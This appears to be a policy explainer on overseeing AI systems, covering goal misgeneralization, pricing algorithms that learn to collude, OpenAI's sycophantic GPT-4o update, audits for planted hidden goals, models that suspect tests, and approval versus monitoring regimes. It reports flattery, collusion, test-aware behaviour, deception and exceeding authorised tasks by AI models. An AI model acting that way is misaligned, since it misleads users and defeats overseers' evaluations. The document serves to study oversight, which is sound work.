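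A sound objective can also lead to bad behaviour. The standard demonstration is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Agents earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and still ran skilfully to the end, because they had learned to go right rather than to seek the coin.

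A count of coins can hide this. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The small advantage may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. Agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. In another game, agents were rewarded for opening chests, but they collected every key they could find before opening the remaining chests, even when they had far more keys than they needed.

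More varied training helped: the agents became much better at pursuing the coin when the researchers placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

These were small game-playing agents, so we can infer little about current language models from the exact figures. But the results show that reading the reward function may not reveal what a system has learned. Ordinary output tests would also have missed the problem, because the agents performed well as long as the coin stayed in its usual place. The researchers discovered it only by testing the agents in conditions that training had not covered.

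### Pricing algorithms with a lawful objective

Examining only a system's objective can miss problems in what the system learns to do. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave pricing algorithms in a simulated market the objective of maximising profit, which no competition authority objects to. The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each possible action. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating with one another. The threat of punishment, a phase of retaliation followed by a gradual return to cooperation, kept prices high. The result held when the researchers varied costs, demand and the number of sellers, but a simulation does not show how often this happens in real markets.

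*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposed that regulators use a statistical test to look for collusion in the data that sellers collect. The test relies on regret, the extra profit a seller could have made by pricing differently. For example, a shop that buys an item for £4 might sell 100 a day at £10 or 160 a day at £8. If it charges £10, it makes £600 a day when it could make £640, so its regret is £40 a day. An algorithm that is adapting to the market should find the better price in time, so regret that never shrinks is suspicious.

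*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) develops the audit further. Where the data are compatible with several levels of regret, the auditor assumes the highest. The paper also explains why the test should use calibrated regret, which shows, for each price the seller charged, whether another would have done better on those occasions. An algorithm can pass a weaker test, which compares the seller's results with those from the best single price, even while a competitor is manipulating it into charging too much.

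A seller can still evade the refined audit by acting as though its costs are higher than they are. If the shop pretends that the item costs £6, its apparent profit is £400 at a price of £10 and only £320 at £8, so the regret disappears. The auditor therefore needs separate evidence about costs. The audit still examines outputs, but it covers a long series of prices because nobody could tell from a single £10 price whether the seller was colluding.

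### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company changed the rewards for a widely used model in April 2025, and the model began to flatter people. OpenAI trains its chat models by scoring their answers on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and then making high-scoring answers more likely. The mix of signals and their weights shape the final behaviour.

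The update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user votes, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If votes are added with a weight of 0.3, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.95 to 0.87. If another change with the same bias raises the effective weight to 0.6, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.14 to 1.10. Someone who tested either change alone would have seen the honest answer score higher.

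OpenAI's usual tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when its metrics looked good.

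An output test for flattery would probably have caught the problem, and the expert testers who noticed something wrong were looking at outputs. Someone examining the objective, by asking which answers would score highest under the new mix, might well have thought of flattery, but OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and still did not test for it. The most practical lesson is that a change in the reward should determine which outputs the developer tests next. This lesson rests on the company's own early assessment, which does not separate the effect of the votes from that of the other changes.

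### How well anyone can read a trained model's aims

An examiner can read the tutor's specified objective in a file. The tutor's learned aim is somewhere in its weights, and the main ways to look for it are to infer it from behaviour or to inspect the model's internal activity.

*Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that infinitely many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which makes it hard to infer a system's objective from what it does. At release, the tutor's mix of 90% exercises and 10% games is what one would expect both from a program whose objective is learning and which gives pupils occasional breaks, and from a program whose objective is minutes and which has only begun to discover games. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models and suggests estimating a range of plausible reward functions instead of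 choosing one.

Knowing a system's objective may not be enough to predict its conduct, which also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to get the best results for patients. Two different sets of beliefs fit all the existing data equally well, but they disagree about new patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one set, treatment 1 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 20% of the time, while under the other, treatment 0 succeeds 80% of the time and treatment 1 succeeds 40% of the time. An observer who knows the AI's objective and has seen every past decision therefore can't tell which treatment it will choose for these patients.

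However, they also show that an observer can sometimes prove that a competent AI with an accurate picture of its original surroundings will not choose a particular action in new ones. Inference may be easier in simple settings. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports nearly perfect inference of agents' motivations in a navigation task, but success below 50% for their belief systems.

Language models raise a further difficulty because they may notice when someone is testing them. According to *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026), the usual methods for inferring a system's aims assume that it behaves the same way whether or not anyone is collecting data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) casts doubt on that assumption. Its method turns a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works, into readable text. One copy of the model describes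 the activations, a second tries to rebuild them from the description, and training improves both until the rebuilt activations closely match the originals. The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

To test whether such tools can reveal a model's aims, researchers plant a hidden aim in a model and ask an auditor to find it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the new tool identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, and those without it in less than 3%. Anthropic warns that the tool's descriptions are sometimes wrong and may include invented details.

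Success rates are higher in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. One correct guess counted as success, which is a generous standard. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which uses a second model to write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue. Tools that read or alter internal activity did worse than this tool. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

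*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) reported a method that worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had chosen these seven from 13 because they showed the planted behaviour in more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an unmodified model did. The result is encouraging, but this screening limited it to models with conspicuous behaviours.

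Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behaviours that models had developed without anyone planting them. An AI predictor read a conversation and predicted whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including Anthropic's, did not improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behaviours.

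Changing the prompt and running the model again was far more informative. Gemma-3-27B, for example, misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30. A full investigation of this kind cost one or two dollars. An overseer can therefore often find what triggers a particular behaviour, but no current method can certify what a large model's goals are. If a developer says it has checked its model's goals, the overseer should ask which behaviours it looked for and how often the same method finds deliberately planted ones.

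### The case for examining the learning process

In the CoinRun training levels, the coin never moved, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Anyone could have noticed this by looking through the levels, without testing the finished agent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states formally that if the training environment does not distinguish between two goals, training in it may produce a system that pursues the wrong one elsewhere. An overseer can look for such ambiguities in the data before examining what the model has learned.

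The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most learned to pursue one object and then a second. They gave each agent 276 choices between pairs of objects, most of which it had never pursued in training. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, and what they had learned to value in the first stage still influenced them after the second. When the two target objects shared a colour or shape, reversing the order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

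Two agents with the same current objective may therefore behave differently because of their pasts. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicted an agent's preferences from its training history with good accuracy. Training in their mazes is much simpler than training a language model, so this is early evidence that training records can help with prediction, and nobody has shown that the method works at full scale.

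Records already help to explain faults after they occur. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic traced the fault to particular training data. In Anthropic's earlier auditing games, the successful tools also worked by helping the auditor trace the problem to the data responsible.

For the tutor, this kind of examination would cover whose sessions count as data, how often the program updates, and how much a single update can change the program. It might also lead to a limit on games. If the company caps them at 15% of sessions, the program can't exceed that share whatever it learns, and the highest possible average is 0.85 × 22 + 0.15 × 30 = 23.2 minutes. The objective is still poor, but the cap limits the damage it can do.

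Examining the learning process requires access that outsiders rarely have, and a large model has far more training data than anyone could read. Harmless-looking data can also have harmful effects, as the experiments on misevolution showed.

### What each examination can reveal

| Examine | Can reveal | Cannot reveal | The overseer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Where further learning is likely to push the system | The aim it has actually learned, or how it will act in unfamiliar conditions | The reward signals, their weights, and data on how users respond |
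| Outputs | Harm that has already begun, and conduct under the tested conditions | Conduct after the next update, or when the system does not suspect a test | Realistic cases, a suitable comparison, and a measure of the right harm |
| Learning process | Ambiguous training data, weak feedback, and who or what can influence changes | Exactly how a large model will turn out | Training records, update rules and logs |

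For a locked scan reader, most of the effort should go into examining outputs, because the product has stopped learning. For the tutor, the objective is the best place to start. An examiner who has the formula and two averages can predict the move towards games in a few minutes, before any pupil has used the program. The company would then have a reason to cap the games and keep measuring what pupils learn.

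The online shop has fewer options, because its supplier controls the language model and may not disclose how the model is trained. The shop can examine its own agent's instructions, notes and customer ratings, but it has to judge the model itself mostly by its outputs. It could still ask the supplier to tell it whenever the reward signals change, so that it knows when to test again and what to look for.

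## Decide what to settle before release and what to leave to monitoring

An overseer has to decide when to examine a system as well as what to examine. A fault found before release costs the developer money and delays the release. If the same fault is found a month later, it may already have hurt people, though by then developers and overseers know far more about how the system behaves in use. Much of the disagreement about one-time approval and continuous oversight is about how bad the early harm could be and how much the later evidence would add.

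### What approval can do that a recall cannot

In 1937 S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid version of sulfanilamide, a drug for throat infections. The company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. The FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, but more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required drug makers to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) retells the story to introduce a proposal for approving frontier AI models before release.

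Recalling a drug helps only people who have not yet taken it, and some harm from AI is just as hard to undo. A hospital can retrain an AI system that misses too many cancers on scans, but it can't get patient records back once an AI agent has emailed them to strangers. A developer also can't withdraw a model after people have downloaded its weights.

Requiring approval also shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. The company has to show that its product is safe enough, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the product stays off the market. Without this requirement, the regulator has to show that the product is dangerous, usually with data that the company holds. Salvador expects the shift to lead developers to disclose safety information that they now keep to themselves.

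The regulator also has more leverage before release, because the company wants its approval. Once hospitals have reorganised their work around a scan reader, withdrawing it disrupts patients' care, so the regulator will hesitate to act on a suspicion.

### What 10,000 clean tests can prove

An approval is only as good as its tests, and tests are a sample. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a developer runs a chatbot through 10,000 test conversations and finds no serious failure. If each conversation fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

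(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / 10,000

With a million conversations a day, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 means 300 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, even zero. But a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 conversations, or 100 times a day, has a 37% chance of passing the test.

The developer would need about three million tests without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure a day. Real use produces that many conversations in three days, which is a strong argument for monitoring as long as somebody notices the failures. The bound also assumes the tests resemble real use. The true failure rate may be higher than the bound if users ask for things no tester thought of, or if the model behaves better in conversations that look like tests.

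Whether 300 failures a day is acceptable depends on the failure. That rate may be acceptable for clumsy answers, but not for usable instructions for a weapon, and random testing can hardly rule out failures that rare. For the worst harms, approval has to rest on other evidence, such as tests showing that the model lacks the ability to cause them, or that several separate safeguards would all have to fail before they could happen.

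### Delay, postponed fixes and capture

Salvador writes that FDA reviewers have 6 to 10 months to decide on a new drug after years of trials, and that patients who would benefit have to wait. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) similarly predicts that American limits on frontier models will slow innovation and help Chinese competitors. A regulator may also be too cautious, because the victims of a bad product are easier to identify than the people who would have gained from a delayed one.

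Delay is especially harmful when the change is a safety fix. If a flaw causes 20 failures a day and the repair needs a 30-day review, 600 more failures occur during the review. A developer may even leave a small flaw unfixed to avoid reopening the approval, a concern Gerke and colleagues raised about medical software.

Another danger is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Regulators learn much of what they know from those companies, and large companies can afford compliance staff that a new competitor can't. But the government can also pressure companies. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration able to block a laboratory's revenue can extract concessions from it, which may serve the public interest at first but later limit speech.

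### Fifty updates and one yearly review

Even a perfect test says little about a version that did not exist when the test took place. Suppose a developer updates its chatbot 50 times a year, and each update independently has a 1% chance of being harmful. (These figures are invented too.) The chance of at least one harmful update in the year is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.395, or about 39.5%

If a regulator reviews the chatbot only once a year, a harmful update will stay in use for about 182 days on average, because it is equally likely to arrive at any time between reviews. If the harmful version fails in one conversation in 1,000, and there are a million conversations a day, monitoring that detects the problem in 14 days would reduce the number of failures from about 182,000 to 14,000.

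The comparison changes if the harm happens in the first hour. An update might cause an agent to publish customers' files the first time it opens them. Monitoring with a delay of 14 days, or even one day, would then prevent none of the damage. Salvador mentions a case of fast harm from 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped about $1 trillion off share values.

Only a check before the update goes live can prevent harm that fast. If the check catches 80% of harmful updates, the risk per update falls to 0.2% and the yearly risk to about 9.5%. But the check can't be a full approval every time, because with a 30-day review for each of 50 updates a year, about four reviews would be under way at any moment and every repair would reach users a month late.

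Continuous oversight can also catch changes outside the system. As Salvador notes, researchers found that sufficiently capable language models did better at many tasks when asked to reason step by step. This made earlier tests of what the models could do out of date, even though the weights had not changed.

The 14 days in the illustration may be optimistic, because monitoring can't detect a problem before there is evidence of it. OpenAI noticed the flattery in its GPT-4o update within days because the behaviour was conspicuous and millions of people were talking to the model. But when a scan reader misses a cancer, the hospital may not find out until the patient returns with symptoms months later.

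Monitoring needs logs, access and people for as long as the system is in use, and the shortage of skilled evaluators makes that expensive. It also relies on companies to share information. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) points out that companies may stop sharing if their disclosures can trigger enforcement, so it recommends that the threshold for a review not depend on what they volunteer.

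### Rules before harm and liability after it

Economists debate a related question, whether to control a danger with safety rules that apply in advance or with liability, which makes whoever caused the harm pay for it. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Steven Shavell, 1984) set out the standard analysis. Liability is attractive because a company that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to take every precaution worth its cost, and no regulator has to work out which precautions those are.

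That reasoning can fail in two ways, which a small example shows. Suppose a safety check costs a developer £1 million and lowers the chance of a £500 million disaster from 2% to 1%. On average the check prevents £5 million of harm, so it is well worth doing. But the developer will compare the cost with its own expected saving, and will run the check only if

*c* < Δ*p* × *q* × min(*h*, *A*)

Here *c* is the cost of the check, Δ*p* the reduction in risk, *q* the chance that victims successfully sue, *h* the harm and *A* the developer's assets. A developer that owns only £80 million can't lose more than that, so the check reduces its expected loss by 0.01 × £80 million = £0.8 million. That is less than the check costs, so the developer will skip it. A developer rich enough to pay in full will also skip the check if victims can trace the harm back to the developer only one time in ten, because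 its expected saving is then £0.5 million.

Shavell favoured rules set in advance where companies could not pay for the harm they might do, or might escape a lawsuit. He favoured liability where companies understood the risks better than the regulator did, and noted that it tends to be cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Both arguments apply to frontier AI, because the damage from a disaster could exceed any company's assets and be hard to trace, but developers understand their models far better than any government does.

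He concluded that society often does best to use both. In a companion model, the best safety standard was lower when combined with liability than when used alone, because the threat of paying damages gives the riskier companies a reason to do more than the minimum. For AI, this is a reason to set modest conditions before release and back them with real liability afterwards.

Shavell's comparison of liability with rules set in advance does not treat continuous oversight separately. Like liability, oversight relies on what happens when the product is used, but an overseer can act before anyone has a legal claim. Oversight also reduces the regulator's ignorance, the main objection to rules set in advance, because the overseer keeps learning about the product.

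### A schematic for approving frontier models

Salvador's proposal is the most detailed description of what approval would involve for frontier AI. Salvador bases the process on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would run it. The process has five stages, and the developer needs the regulator's agreement to move from one to the next.

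During ideation, the developer discusses its plans informally and reports how much computing power it intends to use. The process covers training runs above 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), a level no model had reached when Salvador wrote. The regulator could also include a smaller model with an unusual design.

Before training a model, the developer applies for permission. It describes the model and its data, gives a timetable, and explains how it will keep the training run safe and the data centres secure. It also predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training, with a margin of error. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application. Permission is needed this early because a trained model is a file that thieves can copy, even if the developer never releases it.

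During training, the regulator compares the model's abilities with the developer's predictions and can pause the run if the model is far more capable than expected. A developer that underestimates the model therefore risks a pause, but overestimating it means paying for unnecessary safeguards. The regulator also draws up a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer plans a test for each one.

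Aviation has precise requirements of this kind. For example, emergency lights must stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because of its new features. An AI requirement might set a maximum rate of biased answers on a particular benchmark. Salvador concedes that such a specific list could miss something important while giving an illusion of safety, and suggests that early lists may need to rely more on broad principles.

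To show compliance, the developer runs the tests and argues that the results meet each requirement. The regulator has full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without saying beforehand which ones, and may add private tests. If the model fails, the developer can retrain it, which means repeating a large share of the tests, or accept narrower conditions of use. Once the model is approved, the developer receives a document that specifies where and how it may deploy the model, and instructions for keeping the model safe.

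After deployment, the certificate does not need regular renewal. The developer and the regulator retest the model with the latest techniques for bringing out its abilities, the developer reports incidents and near misses, and inspectors visit. The regulator can fine the company or suspend or revoke the certificate. If the developer retrains the model to fix a safety problem, it notifies the regulator, which may repeat some tests while the model stays in use. Safety fixes would therefore arrive quickly, but a faulty fix could reach users before anyone outside the company had checked it.

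Salvador presents the scheme as approval regulation, but its last stage is continuous oversight, and a recall power is part of the case for it. Salvador models the scheme on the FAA, which had to ground the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024 after certifying it.

Parts of the schematic are out of date. Salvador assumed that developers release a new generation every one to two years, but OpenAI had government clearance for a broad launch of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Computing power is also an unreliable filter. Salvador gives the example of Mistral-7B, a late-2023 model that outperformed the best model of 2021 with one-fortieth as many parameters.

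A more basic limitation is that the process covers the model and not the products built on it. The experiments on agents described earlier suggest that memory, tools and workflow can undo much of the assurance such a certificate would provide. Salvador also lists problems without ready solutions, such as companies secretly using uncertified models internally and the lack of reliable experiments for many requirements.

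### Executive Order 14409

The United States has since tried something less formal. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which reversed what Cameron (2026) describes as a hands-off approach in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, in April.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days. TechTarget (2026) reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days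 of access.

Under the order's text, the 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who would use the models to strengthen their defences before everyone else gets access. News reports often describe the period as a review before public release. The order does not specify a passing mark, and it rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute authorising it.

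The order's review is formally an early look at a model, not an approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the review could fall short if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also leaves the funding unclear and has no provision for covered models that developers change after release.

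It soon became doubtful whether "voluntary" was the right word. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's new public model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

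An official called the controls a last resort after hours of "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same things, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders agreed. Outsiders can't easily judge who was right because the government disclosed no specific threat and had published no criteria for such an order. The episode shows that a government can take a frontier model offline within hours. Continuous oversight needs that power, but the episode also shows how blunt it is without rules.

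Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both describe the result as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a model, but it objects to one person holding that power in secret.

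### The August framework

The administration completed its framework at the start of August, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). On 4 August, more than ten companies went to the White House to review it. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, 高 (2026) reports for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the framework applied only to closed models, and that officials did not plan to test models with downloadable weights for the time being. Nobody can withdraw these models after release, so the framework exempts the models for which prior approval matters most.

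More than 25 organisations from the left and right then asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers had mostly missed the preview, so the largest companies knew the rules while their competitors had to guess. Capture would be hard to detect under this arrangement, though the arrangement doesn't prove that it occurred. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that even which models it covered was unclear.

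The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the design for letting the NSA's director both help set the standard and make the final decision on which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models, while agencies keep the final decision. It also calls for public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

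The Atlantic Council concentrates on orders made after release, and recommends public criteria, a notice period and a right of appeal. An emergency order would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. These rules might not have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown, but they would have required the government to set out its evidence. They would suit other regulators too, since a company can cooperate with regulators more easily when it knows the limits of their power.

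### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also set its own conditions for release. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release that October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

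This time, concerns about behaviour stopped a release, at a commercial cost, though they had not stopped the flattering GPT-4o update. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that month.

Testers inside the company have full access to the model and can stop a release before any customer depends on it, advantages that a regulator would struggle to match. But OpenAI writes the standard, runs the tests and decides whether the model has passed. The Federation of American Scientists' objection to the NSA's role therefore applies here, with more force because OpenAI also earns the revenue. One refusal is good evidence that the review can block a release, but outsiders can't learn from it how many doubtful models have passed, or whether OpenAI would keep the standard if a competitor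 were ahead.

### Matching the form of oversight to the harm

Approval deserves most of the effort where harm would be severe, fast or permanent and a test can reveal it before release. It also works better for a system that rarely changes, since the evidence stays relevant longer. Monitoring deserves more effort where each failure is small and reversible, failures show up quickly, and the system or its surroundings change often. Monitoring is of little use if the overseer can't stop the system.

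The hardest case is a severe harm that no available test can rule out. Approval would rest on weak evidence, and monitoring would detect the harm too late to prevent it. The remaining option is to limit what the system can do or who can use it, for example by withholding a dangerous tool or admitting only a few vetted users, such as trusted partners who see the model first.

Most real systems need a mixture:

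| System | Settle before release | Leave to monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Locked scan reader | Sensitivity, specificity and intended use | Accuracy in each hospital as scanners and patients change |
| Maths tutor that learns in use | The reward, and a cap on games | What pupils learn, and the share of games |
| Shop's refund agent | The £100 limit, and which tools and files it can reach | The pattern of refunds, and new notes and procedures |
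| Frontier model | Dangerous abilities, safeguards and security of the weights | Misuse, ways around the safeguards, and new tools that extend its abilities |

Medicines are usually approved first and then subject to a duty to report harm, with the regulator reviewing new safety data every 6 to 12 months. Medical software can also have a change control plan, so that foreseeable updates need no new review. Some American states do not require approval for frontier models. They rely instead on published safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois also requires independent audits from 2028.

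Whatever the mix of approval and monitoring, the overseer should settle how monitoring will work before release, while the developer still needs permission. This includes access to logs, a tested way to restore the previous version, a named person who can switch the system off, and agreed conditions for doing so. The shop can agree to all this in an afternoon before its agent issues any refunds, but agreement will be much harder once the agent handles every complaint and the staff who used to do so have left.

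## Decide which changes need a new approval

An overseer who approves a system should also decide which changes will end the approval. Without a rule, a cautious developer may submit every small repair for review, while a less cautious one may keep selling a very different product under the old approval. Medical regulators have based their rules on the kind of change, how much it alters performance, and whether the developer described it in advance.

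One update to the scan reader shows how far these rules differ. Suppose a new hospital installs version 1. Its scanners come from a manufacturer whose images were rare in the training data, and version 1 marks only 78% of the cancers there. The maker adds 20,000 of the hospital's mammograms to the training data, keeps the network's design and trains version 2, which marks 88%. On the maker's original test set of 200 cancers, version 2 marks 178, compared with 172 for version 1. The false alarm rate stays the same. (These figures are invented.) Version 2 looks better both at the hospital and on the test set, but the regulator has approved only version 1.

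### The United States: changes agreed in advance

The FDA proposed change control plans in its 2019 discussion paper, and in December 2022 Congress gave it explicit authority to accept them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan should contain, and the FDA issued the current version in August 2025. A maker submits the plan with its application for the device. If the FDA accepts both, the maker can carry out the planned changes without another application. Makers can use these plans on all the main routes to market: 510(k), De Novo (for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk) and premarket approval (for the riskiest devices) (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

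The first part of a plan, the Description of Modifications, lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. For the scan reader, an entry might be "retrain the existing network on mammograms from additional hospitals, including those with scanners from manufacturers A, B and C, to raise sensitivity".

The Modification Protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The scan reader's protocol would describe who labels the new mammograms, how the maker keeps test cases out of the training data, what sensitivity and specificity a new version must reach, and how hospitals will learn of the update. The maker must also link each change on the list to the part of the protocol that deals with it.

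In the Impact Assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. One risk for the scan reader is that training on the new hospital's images could make it worse at the old hospitals.

A plan does not cover a new intended use or any change missing from the list. The FDA's 2019 paper gave the example of an app that helps dermatologists assess skin lesions. Under its plan, the maker could extend the app to images from additional cameras, but a version for patients to use by themselves would need a new review. The guidance is not binding, so a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

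If the scan reader's plan includes the entry above and the new scanners come from manufacturer B, the maker can release version 2 after it passes the tests in the protocol, keeping the results on file. If they come from manufacturer D, the plan does not cover the update, so the ordinary rules for software changes apply. The maker will then probably need a new submission because the retraining significantly affects performance.

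In principle, a plan could allow a device to update itself, with the protocol's tests running automatically. But devices that learn in use remain rare, and Afdideh and colleagues report that even a change within an accepted plan requires controlled validation. So far, plans have mainly made versioned updates quicker. Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues (2021) expected this in *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices*, writing of the FDA's proposal, "If this is a paradigm shift, it is a small one". The regulator still examines changes, but before the maker has built them.

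### China: the kind of change and the measured difference

China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) divides software updates into major changes, which need a new submission, and minor ones, which the maker handles through its own quality system. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes how this applies to AI. A change to the algorithm normally counts as major. A change that comes only from new training data is major if the difference in performance from the last registered version is statistically significant, whether performance improved or declined.

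Version 2 keeps the algorithm and adds data, so its status depends on a statistical test. Both versions read the same 200 cancers. Suppose that 14 of them are marked only by version 2 and 8 only by version 1, which accounts for the difference of 6. A standard test for paired results like these (McNemar's test) divides the difference by its typical random variation:

*z* = (14 − 8) / √(14 + 8) ≈ 1.28

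By convention, a difference is significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. This difference is not significant, so the change would be minor. With 2,000 cancers and the same proportions, *z* would be (140 − 80) / √220 ≈ 4.05, and the same improvement would be major.

The result also depends on where the maker tests. Suppose it tests on 100 cancers from the new hospital instead, and version 2 catches 13 that version 1 missed but misses 3 that version 1 caught. Then *z* = 10 / √16 = 2.5, and the change is major.

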